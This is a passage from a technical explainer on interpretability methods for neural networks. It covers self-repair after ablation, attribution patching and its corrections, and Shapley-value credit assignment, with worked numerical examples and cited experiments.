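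Some of the repair happens without any other component changing its output. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the final layer normalisation divides by a smaller scale s′ instead of s, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in direct effect

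If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio s/s′ is 1.02 (again made-up numbers), the first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale produces nearly all the self-repair in the earlier example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Rescaling affects the logit difference less because that difference is usually smaller than the logit. If the difference starts at 3, the same rescaling adds only 0.06.

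Another part of the self-repair came from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less once the head is removed. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that self-repair had a single explanation.

When components are removed one at a time, self-repair can make both a main component and its backup look unimportant. The backup makes up for the loss of the main component, but does little in the intact network. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight backup heads, which Wang and colleagues had already identified, made up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

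Gong and colleagues find backup heads by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact network and once with the name movers removed, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact network alone. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage instead of the name movers, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does. The method needs only two runs for each of the 141 candidate heads plus two shared runs, but the researcher has to know the main components beforehand.

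### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) proposes that most backups respond in the same way all the time, and that ablation only changes what they respond to. This differs from the natural description of a backup as a part that switches on when another fails.

In the main experiments, four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, account for much of the verdict. Replacing their values with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's margin in favour of the right verdict.

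Let a be a core neuron's value on a statement and a′ its value on the partner. Write m for the midpoint between them and Δ for a′ − a. Replacing the neuron's value with v then amounts to a dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose the neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that m = 4 and Δ = −4. For the true statement, the possible replacements give these doses:

| Replacement | v | Dose λ |
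|---|---|---|
| Its own value (no change) | 6 | 1 |
| The midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| The partner's value | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Only setting the neuron to the midpoint between its values for the true and false statements removes its information about whether the statement is true. Setting it to zero pushes it further towards "false" than the false statement does. Mean ablation can overshoot too. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 4, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 for this pair. For a pair with the values 5.2 and 4.8, it gives a dose of −5, which puts the neuron five times as far from the midpoint as the false statement does. In the actual models, mean ablation gave doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude.

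The next step is to measure a later unit r at each dose. Its contribution E is the part of the margin that disappears when r, too, receives the value it has on the partner statement. The proposed law is a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is the strength of the connection to the core. A unit with negative γ is a counterweight, because it opposes the core's signal, and a unit with positive γ is a relay.

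One counterweight in Llama 3 8B has γ = −0.032 and, for true statements, own = −0.011. It contributes −0.043 in the intact model (λ = 1), which works slightly against the right verdict, −0.011 at λ = 0, and +0.021 at λ = −1. According to the law, the neuron subtracts a fixed proportion of the core's signal throughout, so once that signal points the wrong way, the subtraction favours the right verdict. An experimenter who compared only the values at λ = 1 and λ = −1 might instead conclude that the neuron had changed roles to compensate for the damage.

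Of the 81 later units the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. γ also tended to be larger in magnitude where a unit's input weights lined up with the core's output, so the weights give some indication of which units will seem to compensate. In GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, all as counterweights. Five of the seven were backup heads, but the strongest by far was the copy-suppression head studied by McDougall and colleagues.

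This account explains much of why self-repair looked erratic. The same ablation changes the component's output by a different amount on each prompt, so the apparent repair varies even if every connection is fixed. It also explains why zero, mean and resample ablation can give different amounts of repair for the same component.

The evidence covers two narrow tasks, each with the answer read at a single position. The units for the true-or-false task came from a search for weights that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for units in general. Beyond doses of 1 and −1, the responses flatten out and a straight line usually no longer fits. This is a serious restriction because ordinary ablations often fall outside this range. Even within it, a slightly curved line fits better. The experiments give good evidence that much self-repair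 on these tasks is the release of an existing opposition. They do not show that all of it is, because they do not rule out a component that is idle in the intact network and becomes active only after another is removed.

### Self-repair in larger models

If some components permanently hold an answer back, the amount of repair should depend on how much opposition there is to release. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested this on the John-and-Mary task by dividing the loss exactly:

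loss at the output = contribution removed − suppression released − change in other components − change from rescaling

In one experiment, researchers zeroed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the right name, excluding copy-suppression heads. The network recovered 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the other components for 0.51, and rescaling for the remaining 0.14.

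Gupta and colleagues then removed similar contributions from six Pythia models, which differ in size but saw the same training data in the same order. They also repeated the ablation while holding the responding heads at their original outputs, so that these heads could not compensate. The smallest and largest models gave these results, in logits:

| Model | Contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with backup heads held fixed | Loss with backup and copy-suppression heads held fixed |
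|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the small model, the logit difference rose slightly, so an ordinary ablation would suggest that the removed heads did nothing useful. In the large model, removing a similar contribution clearly lowered the logit difference. The main difference was copy suppression, which normally subtracts about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model has less suppression to lift when the heads are removed. Backup heads still respond in the large model, since holding them fixed increased the drop by 0.30.

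Ablation alone could lead a researcher to conclude that these heads matter only in the larger model, although they contribute about as much in both. Holding the responding heads fixed largely removes that discrepancy, but the researcher must first find out which heads respond. The same problem affects engineers who compress models. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of such heads at 4-bit precision, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between. A change that looks harmless when tested on a small model can therefore do real damage in a larger one.

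## Estimating the effect of many parts with gradients

Activation patching takes one run per component, which is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but not for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates every component's effect from three passes through the network. Some of its estimates are badly wrong, and later methods try to detect or correct them.

### Attribution patching

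Let a be a component's value in the run under study and a + δ its value on the other input. Write M(a) for the output measure as a function of this one value, with all later parts of the network recomputed. Activation patching measures

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

A Taylor series approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. Attribution patching uses only the first-order term:

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

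The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which the output changes with each number in the component's value. If the gradient is (2, −1) and the component's value changes by δ = (0.5, −0.3), the estimated change in the output is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.3) = 1.3.

One backward pass computes the gradients for all components. It works from the output towards the input, reusing the gradients it has already computed. For example, suppose the output is 3 × n2, where n1 and n2 are neurons and n2 = 5 × n1. The gradient for n2 is 3, so the gradient for n1 is 3 × 5 = 15. Training uses the same procedure. Two forward passes, one on each input, give δ for every component, and each score then takes only a few multiplications.

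In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimated how much compute the method saves on GPT-2 XL with a 100-token prompt. Patching every head at every position would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which together take about as much compute as four forward passes, so it is about 30,000 times faster. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the same method to the connections between components. They scored each connection by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

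The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the component's value. For example, if M(a) = a², a = 1 and δ = −1, the true effect is 0 − 1 = −1. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × (−1) = −2, twice the true effect. The error arises because the slope decreases as a approaches 0, while the estimate uses the slope at a = 1 for the whole change. The next term of the Taylor series, half the second derivative times δ², is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1. Adding it gives −1, which is exact because the series for a² has no further terms.

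The estimate can also miss an effect completely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of moving x back to 0 is also 0, although the output would fall by 1. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of failure that make important components look unimportant. Nanda considers such misses worse than false alarms, because a researcher can check the highest-scoring components by activation patching but has no reason to look at the rest.

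Nanda found the approximation decent for small parts, such as the outputs of single heads, but poor for the whole residual stream. It can also work in one model and fail in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one of these models, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was only 0.089. For changes to the direction named in an instruction, attribution patching predicted a large positive effect, but the effect measured by activation patching was negative.

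### Integrated gradients and conductance

One remedy is to average the gradient over the whole change. In the a² example, the slope falls evenly from 2 to 0, so its average is 1, and multiplying by the change of −1 gives the true effect, −1. For the function that goes flat, the average slope between 0 and 2 is ½, so the estimate is ½ × 2 = 1, which is also correct.

Sundararajan and colleagues call this method integrated gradients and designed it for input features such as pixels. It compares the input x with a baseline x′, for example a black image, and gives feature i the score

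(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

where F is the network's output. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the average takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that uniqueness results for integrated gradients fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Other reasonable methods give different scores. For example, suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole line, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice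 between these answers somewhat subjective.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) extended the method to hidden neurons to give a score called conductance. The original formula sums the credit that flows through a neuron from every input feature, which was slow to compute. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proved that a simpler calculation gives the same result. This calculation moves the input from the baseline in small steps, multiplies the change in the neuron's value at each step by the output's gradient with respect to that neuron, and adds up the products.

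Suppose that a neuron has the value y = 2x, the output is min(y, 1), and x goes from 0 to 1. In the first half, y rises from 0 to 1 and the gradient of the output with respect to y is 1, so this half contributes 1. In the second half, y rises from 1 to 2 but the gradient is 0, so this half contributes nothing. The neuron's conductance is therefore 1, while using only the gradient at x = 1 would give 0.

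Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of neurons that detect one pattern across the image. Removing an average of 3.7 of the filters with the highest conductance was enough to change the predicted label. But the plain product of gradient and activation correlated more strongly than conductance with the effects of removing single filters (0.92 against 0.79). Dhamdhere and colleagues think this test favours the plain product because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of a layer's neurons together in a network that recognises handwritten digits, and found the two methods about equally accurate. They still warn against the plain gradient in general because of flat regions like the one above.

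Conductance also differs from activation patching because all the neurons change together, so each neuron's score is its share of a joint effect. Suppose the output is a × b and both values change from 1 to 0. Patching either one alone lowers the output by 1. When they change together, the gradient for a is b, which falls from 1 to 0 and averages ½, so a and b each get a score of −½.

To estimate the result of activation patching, a researcher has to move one component at a time and hold the rest fixed, which takes a lot of computation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task. Moving all the components together takes ten passes per prompt. Li and Subramani used a version of this faster method, called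 EAP-IG, to score parts in their comparison of coarse and fine circuits.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it backwards, dividing each part's share among the parts that fed into it. Its rules aim to keep the total the same at every layer. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from this procedure. The cost is still two forward passes and one backward pass. Most of the rules for transformers treat something as constant during the backward pass:

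| Operation | Rule for the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Hold the scale it divides by constant |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Nonlinear function in an MLP | Treat it as multiplication by a constant, its output divided by its input |
| Product of two signals | Give each signal half the credit |

If we treat a² as the product a × a, the last rule halves the gradient from 2 to 1, and the estimate for a change from 1 to 0 becomes −1, which is correct. For a change from 1 to 0.5, the true effect is −0.75, but the gradient gives −1 and the rule gives −0.5, so both are off by 0.25. The rules therefore don't guarantee a better estimate, and the evidence for them comes from experiments.

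In those experiments, the rules improved most on the plain gradient for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where the plain gradient does worst. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested eight models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 pairs of John-and-Mary prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for their method.

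In the John-and-Mary circuit, four heads help by changing where the name movers attend. Holding the attention weights constant gives them no credit for this. Sundararajan and colleagues object more generally that relevance propagation can give different scores in two networks that compute the same function, whereas gradients cannot. This objection seems weaker for internal components than for pixels, because two such networks may not have the same components. Still, a component's score can depend on how the later layers carry out their calculation.

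*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that needs no counterfactual input. It takes the direction in the final residual stream that raises the target token's logit and propagates it backwards through a linear approximation of the network. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction propagated to its position. Unlike direct logit attribution, this score includes effects that pass through later layers.

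### Self-repair inside attention

Attribution patching approximates activation patching, so even a perfect estimate would miss components when others compensate for their removal. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found that such compensation can happen within a single attention head (*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*).

A head gets its attention weights by applying softmax to a raw score for each position. Suppose the weights on three positions are 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If an experimenter suppresses the first score, softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only if the experimenter suppresses both scores.

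The gradient vanishes for the same reason. If sⱼ is the weight on position j and gⱼ is the output's gradient with respect to that weight, the gradient with respect to the raw score is

sⱼ × sum over other positions k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

In the example, g is 1, 1 and 0 at the three positions. The first two values are equal and the third position has almost no weight, so the gradient for the first score is close to 0.

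Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, changes the backward pass in three ways. It recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even. If the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08 for the first score (before a constant factor for the temperature), so the score no longer seems irrelevant. The forward pass stays the same, and so does the network's answer. GIM also holds the scale in layer normalisation constant, which removes the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda identified as a source of self-repair.

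The third change deals with double counting. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both can depend on the same earlier value. For example, if the query is 4 times that value and the key is 5 times it, a value of 3 gives a query of 12, a key of 15 and a product of 180. Reducing the value to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate of that drop is 3 × (4 × 15 + 5 × 12) = 360. GIM halves the gradient, as relevance propagation does.

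GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts together, so it can be worse at predicting the effect of changing one. Zhang and Wang compared its estimates with activation patching of single heads and found larger errors than for plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They note that this doesn't count against GIM for its intended use. It is a reasonable choice for finding parts that back each other up, but not for predicting the effect of a single ablation.

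### The second-order correction

The a² example suggests a more direct repair, which is to calculate the missing term. For a component whose value is a vector, the full expansion is

Δ = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one entry of the gradient changes as one number in the component's value changes. For a vector of 768 numbers, H has 589,824 entries, but Zhang and Wang compute δᵀHδ without writing H out. They run a backward pass to get the gradient, take its dot product with δ, and run a second backward pass on the result to get Hδ. The dot product of δ and Hδ is then δᵀHδ. In practice, this takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

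Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than from the nonlinear function of the patched neuron. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of that function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. A correction based on the neuron's local curvature left errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

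For attention heads and the residual stream this is convincing, because the patch comes after any nonlinear function in the component itself. The results for neurons are less clear. In Pythia 410M, the median error was 35.2% for neurons patched just before their nonlinear function and 4.3% for neurons patched just after it. This gap suggests a neuron's own curvature does matter, even if one can't predict the error without knowing how strongly later layers respond to the neuron. The correction reduced the first error to 11.7% and barely changed the second.

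The size of the second-order term also indicates how far to trust an estimate. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. In the a² example, R = 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5, and the estimate of −2 is wrong by half its size. Near R = 1, the omitted term is about as large as the estimate, so including it could change the estimate's sign. In Pythia 410M, flagging components with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. This flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were wrong by that much.

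A single correction can overshoot if δ is large. For example, if M(a) = a³ and a again changes from 1 to 0, the true effect is −1. The gradient estimate is −3 and the second-order term adds 3, so the corrected estimate is 0. Splitting the change into two steps reduces the error from 1 to ¼. The corrected estimate is −1.5 + 0.75 = −0.75 for the step from 1 to 0.5 and −0.375 + 0.375 = 0 for the step from 0.5 to 0, for a total of −0.75. In general, the bound on the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, while the computation grows linearly with the number of steps.

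Zhang and Wang tested both versions on five model families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They took the five heads with the largest true effects in each case and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
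| Pythia 410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The best result for a large model was on the John-and-Mary task, where the error for Llama 3.1 8B fell by 82%. On factual prompts, five steps reduced the same model's error by only 8%. In Pythia 410M, a single step more than doubled the error, which can happen when the change is too large for one expansion.

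Curvature may not explain all of the remaining error. Integrated gradients applied to one head at a time should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but in Pythia 410M its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Using the same amount of compute, five-step correction did about as well as 10-step integrated gradients on seven of nine tasks and better on the other two.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

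Activation patching can also measure the errors in the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use these measurements to correct the estimates for components they never patch. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign, so the researchers patch a small sample from across the range of estimates and add the median error to every unmeasured estimate. They use the remaining patching runs on the components with the largest estimates.

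With 256 measurements per layer, this correction reduced the average error for neurons in Gemma 2 9B by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same time measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3 32B the reduction was 14% to 18%, although the measurements covered only 1% of the neurons. The sample has to be representative, because the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings when it used the median error from the largest estimates instead.

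Errors can also recur across prompts. For factual prompts, corrections learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. But on the John-and-Mary task in Qwen2.5 7B, the same method increased the error by 52%, so a correction learned on one set of prompts needs checking before use.

### Screening, flagging and correcting

Zhang and Wang recommend a procedure with three steps:

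1. **Screen.** Score every component with attribution patching.
2. **Flag.** Calculate the reliability score and mark the components above a threshold.
3. **Fix.** Apply the second-order correction to the marked components and keep the original estimates for the others.

On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, correcting only the components flagged at a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation. In three other models, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% to 19% of the components, and correcting those reduced the median error by only 10% to 30%.

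The saving in computation is smaller than it appears from these figures, because the reliability score already contains δᵀHδ, the only new quantity in the one-step correction. Anyone who has calculated the score for every component can correct them all with almost no extra computation. The flags are more useful for deciding which components are worth more computation, such as a correction in several steps or an actual patch.

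Attribution patching greatly underestimated the effect of head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which detects repeated names. The head's true effect on the John-and-Mary task is 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, low enough for a researcher to leave it out of the circuit. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above either threshold. The one-step correction raised its rank to 12th and the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the true effect. Patching this one head would have given the exact figure with a single extra run per prompt.

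## Dividing credit among parts that act together

Removing parts one at a time gives too little credit to parts that can replace each other and too much to parts that only work together, even when each effect is measured exactly. In the toy network y = max(n1, n2) + n3, with n1 = n2 = 2 and n3 = 1, setting the neurons to 0 one at a time lowers the output by 0, 0 and 1. These effects add up to 1, although the output is 3. If the network used the smaller of n1 and n2, the output would still be 3, but the effects would be 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5.

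In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in models that answer questions about images. They asked each model to name the main object in a photograph, and blocked one attention head at a time from passing on information about the image. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's logit. The model clearly used the image, but blocking single heads revealed little about which ones it relied on.

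### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in the early 1950s for players who share the winnings of a cooperative game. Start with every part removed, add the parts back in some order, and credit each part with the change it causes. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The toy network has six:

| Order of adding | Credit to n1 | Credit to n2 | Credit to n3 |
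|---|---|---|---|
| n1, n2, n3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| n1, n3, n2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| n2, n1, n3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| n2, n3, n1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| n3, n1, n2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| n3, n2, n1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whichever of n1 and n2 comes first gets the full 2, so over all orders they share it equally.

Let v(S) be the output with only the parts in S intact, minus the output with none intact. For n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

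φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

The Shapley value is the only way of sharing credit that always meets four conditions (also called axioms, though they have nothing to do with the axioms of an ontology):

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to v of all the parts together.
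- **Symmetry.** Two parts get equal shares if adding either one to any set of other parts has the same effect.
- **Null part.** A part that never changes the output gets 0.
- **Additivity.** If the output is the sum of two measures, each part's share is the sum of its shares for the two measures.

Additivity makes it easy to work out the shares for the five-neuron network y = max(n1, n2) + n3 + n4 + n5, where n4 = −4 and n5 = 4. The shares are 1, 1, 1, −4 and 4, which add up to the output of 3 and show that n4 and n5 cancel.

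The four conditions determine the shares only after v is defined. To define it, a researcher has to choose an output measure and a replacement value, and different choices lead to different shares. Exact calculation is also infeasible for most networks, because n parts have 2ⁿ subsets. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

### Sampling random orders

The usual solution is to average over a random sample of orders. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, did this for the filters of image classifiers. They used accuracy as the output to explain, and replaced each removed filter's values with their average. They also used two shortcuts, each of which made the calculation about ten times faster in a network with 2,976 filters. Once removing filters had made accuracy collapse, they counted the remaining filters' contributions in that order as zero. They also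 focused the sampling on filters that might still be among the 100 most important.

They then scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, which classifies everyday photographs. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

The first shortcut works because a network that lacks many filters can no longer do its task. A Shapley value therefore averages over many such failed networks, as well as networks close to the original. Someone who plans to remove a few filters may care only about the networks close to the original.

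In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) released a Python package for the same kind of sampling. It can also give a component a separate share of each number in the output, such as each pixel of a generated image. They applied it to the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Each of the model's 32 layers has eight "experts" and a small routing network that chooses among them for each token. They scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, then tested the model on school maths problems with some experts removed. The full model's accuracy was about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, and removing one high-scoring expert reduced it by about as much. Accuracy fell to zero when they removed the 40 highest-scoring experts.

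Training can affect how much credit is concentrated in a few parts. Dixit and colleagues trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. When training penalised large weights, removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to chance. Networks trained without the penalty still got about half the digits right.

### Fitting a linear model to random removals

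Regression can also estimate shares. The researcher removes many random sets of components, records the outputs, and fits one score per component so that the summed scores of the remaining components best predict each output. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains that, with a particular weighting of the sets, the best-fitting scores are exactly the Shapley values. The KernelSHAP method uses this fact.

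Shah and colleagues use a simpler version, COAR (component attribution via regression), which explains one prediction at a time:

1. **Remove.** Pick a random 5% or 10% of the components, set their weights to zero and record the output. Repeat this many thousands of times.
2. **Fit.** Find the constant b and the scores wᵢ that minimise the squared error of the prediction b + (sum of wᵢ over the intact components).

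The scores were tested on new random sets of the same size, with the correct-class margin as the output. The last two columns give the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs.

| Model | Components | Sets removed per image | Single removals | COAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 82,944 rows of weights | 200,000 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

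The "single removals" column uses each component's separate effect as its score. A gradient estimate of those effects did worse in all three models, and conductance never scored above 0.11. These 2024 results are good evidence that removing components in groups provides information that single removals miss. However, COAR used about 22 times as many runs as single removals on the ResNet-18 and only about 2.4 times as many on the vision transformer. Correlation also ignores scale, so predictions that were all half the right size would still score 1.

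The toy network shows how a linear model can predict well even though it can't represent redundancy exactly. Suppose an experimenter removes each neuron independently with probability q and fits a linear model to the results. With independent removals, the best score for n1 is its average effect over the states of the other neurons. n1 has an effect of 2 if n2 is missing and 0 otherwise, so its score is 2q. With q = ½, the scores are 1, 1 and 1, the same as the Shapley values. With q = 0.1, they are 0.2, 0.2 and 1. The two models make these predictions:

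| Neurons removed | Actual output | Prediction, q = ½ | Prediction, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3.5 | 3.02 |
| n1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.82 |
| n3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.02 |
| n1 and n2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.62 |

The model for q = 0.1 is off by less than 0.2 unless n1 and n2 are both missing. It predicts well because that happens in only 1% of its data. Similarly, COAR's scores for two interchangeable components will be low if the experimenter removes only 5% of the components at a time. These scores estimate what a component adds when a few others are missing, which can differ a lot from its Shapley value.

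A linear fit should therefore work well if most effects roughly add up and the removed sets are small and random. It should do worse on larger sets, and Shah and colleagues found that it does. For a ResNet-50, the correlation of a fit made on removals of 5% fell from 0.65 to 0.48 when they removed 10%. The fit should do worst on sets chosen because their members back each other up, such as GPT-2 small's name movers and their backup heads.

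Kim and colleagues adapted COAR to the attention heads of ten vision–language models. Predicted and actual logits had a correlation above 0.88 in every model. They then blocked every head and restored heads in order of score until the answer's logit had regained 80% of its normal value. This took fewer heads than when they ranked heads by single removals or by attention to the image. In the reverse test, they blocked the top heads in the intact model until the logit fell below 20%. They had to block far more heads than they had needed to restore, and the gap was wider in larger models. This means there can be a lot of redundancy among heads even when the correlation is high.

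### Interactions between components

One score per component can't show whether two components replace each other or need each other. Write x₁ = 1 if n1 is intact and x₁ = 0 if it is not, and likewise for the others. The toy network is then exactly

y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂ + x₃

and the version that takes the smaller of n1 and n2 is

y = 2x₁x₂ + x₃

The product x₁x₂ is an interaction. Its negative coefficient in the first network means n1 and n2 are partly redundant, while its positive coefficient in the second means they affect the output only together. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the parts in it, so n1 gets 2 − 1 = 1 in the first network and 2/2 = 1 in the second. Each neuron has the same Shapley value in both networks. An engineer who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know which case applies, because removing n1 alone has no effect in the first network but removes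 two thirds of the output in the second.

There are as many possible interactions as there are subsets of parts, so in *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) search for the few that matter. They remove random sets of parts, train a collection of small decision trees to predict the output, and read the largest interactions off the trees. In one test, they pruned attention heads from three layers of Llama 3.1 8B at a time and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. The model stayed more accurate when they chose heads by taking interactions into account than when they used a linear fit or the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, also accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers.

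The search assumes that large interactions contain smaller ones that also matter. It can miss a pair of neurons that helps when both are present or both are absent but hurts when only one is present, because neither neuron has an average effect alone.

### Shapley values for axioms

For an ontology, let v(S) be 1 if the axioms in S entail the conclusion and 0 if they don't. Adding an axiom never removes an entailment, so in every order of adding the axioms, exactly one axiom completes the entailment and gets all the credit. An axiom's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which it completes the entailment.

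The justifications for Koala ⊑ ∃eats.Food are {A1, A4} and {A1, A2, A5}. A3 and A6 belong to neither, so they never complete the entailment and get 0. The other four axioms can come in 24 orders:

- A2 completes the entailment if A1 and A5 come before it and A4 comes after it. This happens in 2 orders: A1, A5, A2, A4 and A5, A1, A2, A4.
- A5 completes it in 2 orders for the same reason, with A2 and A5 swapped.
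- A4 completes it if A1 has already come, unless A2 and A5 have come as well. A1 comes before A4 in 12 orders, and A4 is last in 6 of these, which leaves 6.
- A1 completes it in the remaining 14.

The Shapley values are therefore 7/12 for A1, 3/12 for A4, and 1/12 each for A2 and A5. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is ½ for each of A2, A4 and A5. The Shapley value is higher for A4 than for A2 or A5 because A4 needs only A1, while A2 and A5 each need two other axioms.

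The justifications also give these values directly. With xᵢ = 1 if axiom Ai is present,

v = x₁x₄ + x₁x₂x₅ − x₁x₂x₄x₅

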